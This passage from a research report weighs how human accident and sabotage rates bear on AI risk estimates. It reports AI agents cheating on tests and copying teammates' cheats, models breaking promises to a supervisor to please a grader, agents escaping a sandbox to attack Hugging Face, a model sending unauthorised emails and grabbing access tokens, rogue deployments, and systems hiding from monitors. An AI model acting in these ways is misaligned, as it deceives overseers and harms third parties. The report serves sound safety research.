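Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents previously shown an accepted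 cheat, compared with 32% among those shown an empty record.

This resembles a routine violation, in which newcomers learn a shortcut from their colleagues. Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, the experiments are better evidence that exposure causes cheating than most workplace studies. Labeling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it.

### When the grader and the developers disagree

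Cheating rates do not show why a model cheats. It may have learned to aim for high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work during training. This is normally hard to detect, because such a model behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked in three steps:

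1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and compared how often each broke it.

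They put the beliefs into training because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions, or recognise it as a test and act accordingly.

The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

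The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behavior, which suggests that it had already been acting as if the grader cared only about results.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the training run, models sided more and more with the grader against users or developers. The results changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other. Later snapshots might absorb new documents better, but that should have affected both comparisons, so it is unlikely to explain the trend.

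The results do not give a rate for any released product, because developers normally add safety training. But they are unusually direct evidence of what a system's behaviour is aimed at. Højmark and colleagues used copies of a model to do the equivalent of repeating a flight with a pilot who believes something different, which crash investigators cannot do.

### Why cheating is closer to a violation than to sabotage

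Most cheating on tasks does not count as sabotage by the usual test, because the plan would still work if it caused no harm. The agent that deleted another team's file would have freed as much space if nobody had needed the file. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task gains nothing from the supervisor's loss. Like a crew that skips a checklist, these systems pursue an ordinary result and cause harm as a by-product.

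Kouremetis found that warnings reduced cheating, which fits this reading. If cheating means failing, an agent whose goal is to pass has less reason to cheat, but a failing score would not deter an agent whose goal is to do damage.

User reports roughly support this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 0.4% as hidden backdoors (secret ways into a system), which are a more plausible sign of sabotage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users notice an overeager agent more easily than a well-hidden backdoor.

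Tampering with a scorer is harder to classify, because the plan depends on misleading whoever relies on the score. If the only result is an undeserved pass, the act resembles signing off a check that nobody did. But when the agent needs its developers to stop seeing what it is doing, their loss of oversight is a means to its goal, as in sabotage. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

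Cheating can also escalate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to find the test's answers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

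The agents were trying to get a good score, and the answers would have been just as useful if Hugging Face had suffered no damage. By that reasoning, the attack was an extreme violation. But the plan required breaking into another company's systems, so anyone who counts the break-in itself as the harm should call the attack sabotage.

A model's reason for seeking good scores can matter too. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The first is like an employee who cuts corners to meet a target, and the second is more like an insider who behaves well until nobody is checking. Their experiment cannot tell the two models apart, because both act to win the grader's approval while they are being graded.

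## Can human rates of deliberate harm be used to estimate AI risk?

Human rates of deliberate harm can inform only one part of an AI risk estimate, the chance that a trusted operator wants to cause harm. They are a weak guide to that chance because they describe people who mostly form their aims independently and who usually die or go to prison if they act on harmful ones. No published estimate of AI risk appears to start from deliberate operator actions, so the argument for using these rates is reconstructed here from debates about accidents, inventions and insiders.

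### Accident rates as priors

Freitas-Groff comes closest to using accident rates as a prior for AI catastrophe. One of his reference classes is product defects in the United States. About 0.02% of meat by weight was recalled, 1.35% of new drugs were withdrawn over safety problems, and 58.5% of car models had a recall within 50 years of production. But he puts the chance that a faulty component kills the car's owner at only about 3 in a billion. This reference class supports almost any prior, depending on how bad a defect must be to resemble an AI catastrophe, so he gives it little weight.

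He also counts past inventions that an observer might reasonably have feared would wipe out humanity. None did, but a count of zero does not prove that the chance is zero. A standard remedy is to add half a catastrophe and half a safe outcome to the record before working out the share. After n safe inventions, the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1)

With ten kinds of threatening invention, this gives a 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, chance that a new one causes extinction within ten years. Most of that figure comes from the assumed half-catastrophe, not from observed events, and Freitas-Groff suggests treating such estimates as an upper limit.

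He expects benchmarks based on asteroids, pandemics and other known threats to be too low for AI, because an AI system can pursue a goal. This is a good reason to look for past disasters caused by agents. His list includes biological attacks but no deliberate acts by operators.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt recommends looking for technologies that share properties with past drivers of catastrophe, such as epidemics, famines and wars. People start wars on purpose, so the record of large catastrophes includes deliberate harm, though mostly by governments and armies.

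*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explicitly rejects accidents that cause mass deaths as a reference class. It argues that such accidents reveal nothing about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. The essay concedes that AI risk differs from other forecasting problems only in degree, since no reference class is ever clearly correct.

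According to the essay, a forecaster's good record on everyday questions is also little help in judging whether a risk is 1% or one in a million. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of having the better score.

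*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against the *Challenger* launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who have to decide without such data must rely on rough expert judgements. That is a good reason to attempt an estimate of AI risk, but it does not show that any particular accident rate should be used in it.

### Rare aims or good barriers?

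The argument for using deliberate acts to estimate AI risk is that, unlike equipment failures, they come from trusted agents with their own aims. For decades, airlines and power companies have put people in control of dangerous systems without being able to inspect their intentions. Disasters from sabotage have still been rare, with about one confirmed or suspected deliberate crash per 140 million flights. This record provides some fairly reassuring evidence about trusted agents.

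Whether the rarity of sabotage by people is reassuring about AI depends on why it is rare. If barriers keep it rare, developers could build similar barriers around AI systems. But a pilot alone in a cockpit can defeat most of the barriers there, so deliberate crashes must be rare mainly because few pilots want to crash. AI systems may not share the pilots' reasons for not wanting to.

Human rates may be a poor guide to AI risk partly because a pilot who crashes an aircraft normally dies, which deters nearly everyone except people who already want to die. An AI system may have no comparable fear, and if developers shut down one copy, others can keep running. Carlsmith argues that a system might even cause harm to avoid being shut down, so a fear of shutdown could raise the risk.

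Punishment is also hard to apply to AI. Organisations deter human insiders partly by making them feel likely to be caught, but Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. For AI, they suggest deterring the outsiders who might manipulate a system, which does not address a system with harmful aims of its own.

Selection could make AI systems either more or less likely than pilots to cause deliberate harm. Airlines choose pilots from a population in which almost everyone is strongly averse to killing, and then watch them through years of training. An AI system is not guaranteed to have the same aversion, although it may pick some of it up from the human writing it learns from. But developers can retrain or discard a model that behaves badly, which gives them more control over its behaviour than an airline has over a pilot's character.

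The human rates may also be too low. Many published accident rates leave out deliberate crashes, and Martin and Mercer argue that organisations underestimate insider activity because successful insiders hide it. Their argument applies less to airliner crashes, which cannot be hidden.

### Splitting the estimate into factors

These considerations are easier to weigh separately. A simple estimate multiplies four factors:

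expected harmful events = number of operators × chance of a harmful aim × chance of an opportunity × chance of success

The last two chances are conditional. One is the chance that an operator who has the aim gets an opportunity, and the other is the chance that an operator who has both the aim and the opportunity succeeds.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a similar formula for threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. They first estimate the risk without AI, and then how much AI adds. A misaligned AI system has no such baseline, because without AI there is no attacker, so the nearest substitute is human insiders.

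The human record mostly gives the product of the factors, not each factor separately. Seven deliberate crashes in a billion flights, with two pilots on each flight, is a rate of 3.5 crashes per billion pilot-flights. That rate combines aim, opportunity and success, and there is no count of the pilots who intended to crash and then gave up the idea.

**Number of operators.** Airlines can count pilots, but an AI "operator" could be a model, a running copy or a single conversation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and probable per year. For example, a harm with a 1 in 10 billion chance per interaction would happen about 36 times a year in a system with a billion interactions a day. The chance of a harmful aim must therefore be given per model, per copy or per conversation, to match how operators are counted.

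Most of the known motives for deliberate harm by people come from illness, grievance or politics. An AI's harmful aim would come from training or from later instructions and data, so the human rate is a weak basis for estimating how likely an AI is to have one.

Testing AI models directly could give a better estimate. By the Poisson formula used earlier, 3 million independent test runs without a harmful act would put the rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. But the result would apply only to the conditions tested, and only if the model did not behave better because it recognised the test.

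METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". However, it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and noted that the tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour.

**Chance of an opportunity.** A pilot's opportunity to cause harm depends on the flight and on who else is in the cockpit. AI systems often have access to more information than any employee, because companies use them to process more of it. Martin and Mercer add that a system might persuade a manager to extend its access. But most AI systems still have little direct control over physical objects, and a company can record everything a system does at work, which would be very hard to do with its staff.

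METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make one highly robust against security measures, but expected that to change substantially within months. METR was judging what was possible and did not measure how often rogue deployments occur. Companies could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of their information, so less favourable evidence might never have appeared.

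**Chance of success.** A list of crashes cannot give a success rate for deliberate attempts, because it leaves out the ones that failed. The human cases suggest that success depends heavily on the setting and is much easier in a cockpit than at a nuclear plant. An AI system might work faster than any person and know more about past insiders' methods, but it might also have every action checked by a monitor, which is true of few human operators.

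### What can go wrong when multiplying

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar formula. Drawing on theories of crime, they scored 13 AI models on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it.

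The scores correlated strongly with the models' average failure rates (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Across individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. These results are encouraging, but the researchers built each scenario from the same traits that the score measures, which makes a correlation easier to find. The score also ranks models without giving the probability of harm in real use.

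Huang and colleagues also found that extended reasoning made Alibaba's Qwen models more capable and strengthened their misaligned motives. If the factors rise together, multiplying their averages gives too low an answer. Suppose half of all systems have a 2 in a million chance of a harmful aim and a 20% chance of success, while the other half have no chance of either. The averages are 1 in a million and 10%, which multiply to 1 in 10 million. The true average risk is

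½ × 2/1,000,000 × 0.2 = 2 in 10 million

or twice as high. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a remedy, the Bayesian network, in which each probability can depend on the others. The difficulty is that experts then have to supply many more numbers, and they find it hard to give reliable ones.

Uncertainty about a factor can matter even more. Suppose the chance of a harmful aim is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million or 1 in 10,000. The middle value is 1 in a million, but the average is about 34 times higher because almost all of it comes from the largest value. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when factors are this uncertain, and prefers to show the whole range of results. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the average, so it makes sense to report both.

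The number of factors can also affect the answer. Carlsmith, who in 2022 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%, warns that people may be reluctant to give any factor a very high probability, so each extra factor lowers the result. Using too few can make the result too high by hiding how many things must all happen.

The four-factor formula also leaves out the size of the harm. A deliberate airliner crash kills a few hundred people at most, and extrapolating from that to a global catastrophe is guesswork. Freitas-Groff made a similar extrapolation from a database of AI incidents to estimate the chance that a critical incident kills 8 billion people. A normal distribution gave zero, while one that allows for extreme events gave as much as 13 in a million. None of the distributions he tried fitted the data well.

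According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), some researchers think classic probabilistic methods cannot apply to loss of control at all. This view is a fair reason not to treat the product of the factors as a forecast, but it goes too far if the purpose is to find out which factor people disagree about.

### When thousands of operators share one aim

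The formula hides another difference between people and AI systems. Pilots' aims are largely independent, apart from occasional imitation, whereas copies of one AI model come from the same training. Suppose there are 10,000 independent operators, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful aim. The chance that at least one has it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If the 10,000 operators are copies of one model, and either all of them have the aim or none do, the chance that any of them has it is only one in a million, but in that case all 10,000 would have it. The table also includes an intermediate case.

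| | 10,000 independent operators | 10 independent models, 1,000 copies each | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one has the aim | About 1% | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Number with the aim, if any | Almost always 1 | Almost always 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected number with the aim | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Whether shared aims are more dangerous than independent ones depends on how many operators it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one is enough, the independent group is 10,000 times more likely than the group of copies to include an operator who would do it. If thousands have to act together, the independent group is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the copies still could because they all have the same aims.

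Shared aims most weaken safeguards that rely on one operator stopping another. Suppose the 10,000 operators work in 5,000 pairs, and each member of a pair can stop the other. If the operators are independent, the chance that both members of at least one pair have the aim is about 5,000 × (1/1,000,000)², or 1 in 200 million. If they are copies of one model, the chance is 1 in a million, and if that happens, all 5,000 pairs fail together. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another. That should help, but if the vendors use similar data and training methods, it should help less than the calculation for independent operators implies.

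A good safety record is also weaker evidence for AI models, because copies of a model share the same aims. Ten thousand copies of one model are closer to a single observation than to the large sample of human aims in millions of safe flights by different pilots. If developers had released 100 independent models (an invented figure) and none had a harmful aim, the chance that the next model had one could still be as high as 3%, however many copies of each earlier model had run safely.

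Real copies are slightly less uniform than this, because they receive different instructions and data, and the same model may cheat in one run and not in another. A harmful aim might therefore appear only in some copies or under rare conditions. Copying also helps testers, because a fault they find in one copy is probably present in the others, whereas a doctor who finds an illness in one pilot learns almost nothing about the rest. Developers can then correct all the copies at once.

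### Violations or sabotage?

Violations are the better comparison for a system that pursues an assigned goal too hard, as they are for most cheating on tasks, because the system's plan does not depend on causing harm. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, according to an Anthropic report quoted by NDTV. In internal use, it also aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which are digital credentials for accessing other systems. Anthropic attributed the model's limited misalignment to attempts to complete its objective by any means, and thought that better prompting could correct it. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, but the emails and tokens did serve the tasks.

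The choice of comparison makes an enormous difference to how common the behaviour looks, because crews break a rule on about 49% of flights and almost never crash on purpose. It makes much less difference to how common disasters look. Even if violations contributed to every fatal airline accident, at the recent rate of one per 5.6 million flights, the chance that a flight with a violation ended in one would be only

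1 / (5.6 million × 0.49) ≈ 1 in 2.7 million

Violations would then account for at most about 25 times as many fatal crashes as sabotage does.

The low risk per violation may not carry over to AI. Pilots seem to have good judgement about which rules they can safely break, and they risk their own lives if they are wrong. An AI system may lack that judgement, and its mistakes would not put it in physical danger. It may also take shortcuts in settings that do not yet have the layers of protection that make most cockpit violations harmless.

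A violation can also turn into sabotage if an AI system disables its operators' controls to continue. Someone estimating the risk should therefore use violations to judge how often a system will break rules, and sabotage to judge whether safeguards would hold if the system worked against them. There is no good human equivalent for the rate at which violations lead to sabotage, because crews who break rules to finish a job rarely fight the people who tell them to stop.

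### What data would improve the estimate

The most useful new data would be counts of AI agents' attempts at deliberate harm, including failed ones, along with how long the agents had worked and what access they had. Without the hours and access levels, a rise in incidents could mean only that people were using more agents. Developers already have much of this data in their logs.

Developers also need to know how much their monitors miss. They could plant harmful actions in ordinary work and see how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 80% of the planted actions and found eight real ones, the best estimate of the true number would be 8/0.8 = 10. A capable system might hide its actions better than the testers hide theirs, so the true number could be higher.

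Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the specific settings where they will work and monitoring them continuously afterwards. Doing both would also show whether a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. To measure how far models share aims, researchers could check whether models from different developers fail in the same situations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists a related open question about which combinations of capabilities and tendencies are more dangerous than the sum of their parts.

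Data on human operators will improve slowly. At 35 million flights a year, the current rate implies about one deliberate airliner crash every four years, so another decade would add only two or three cases. Records of pilots who planned a crash but abandoned the plan would be more informative, but pilots are unlikely to report such plans unless they can do so confidentially.
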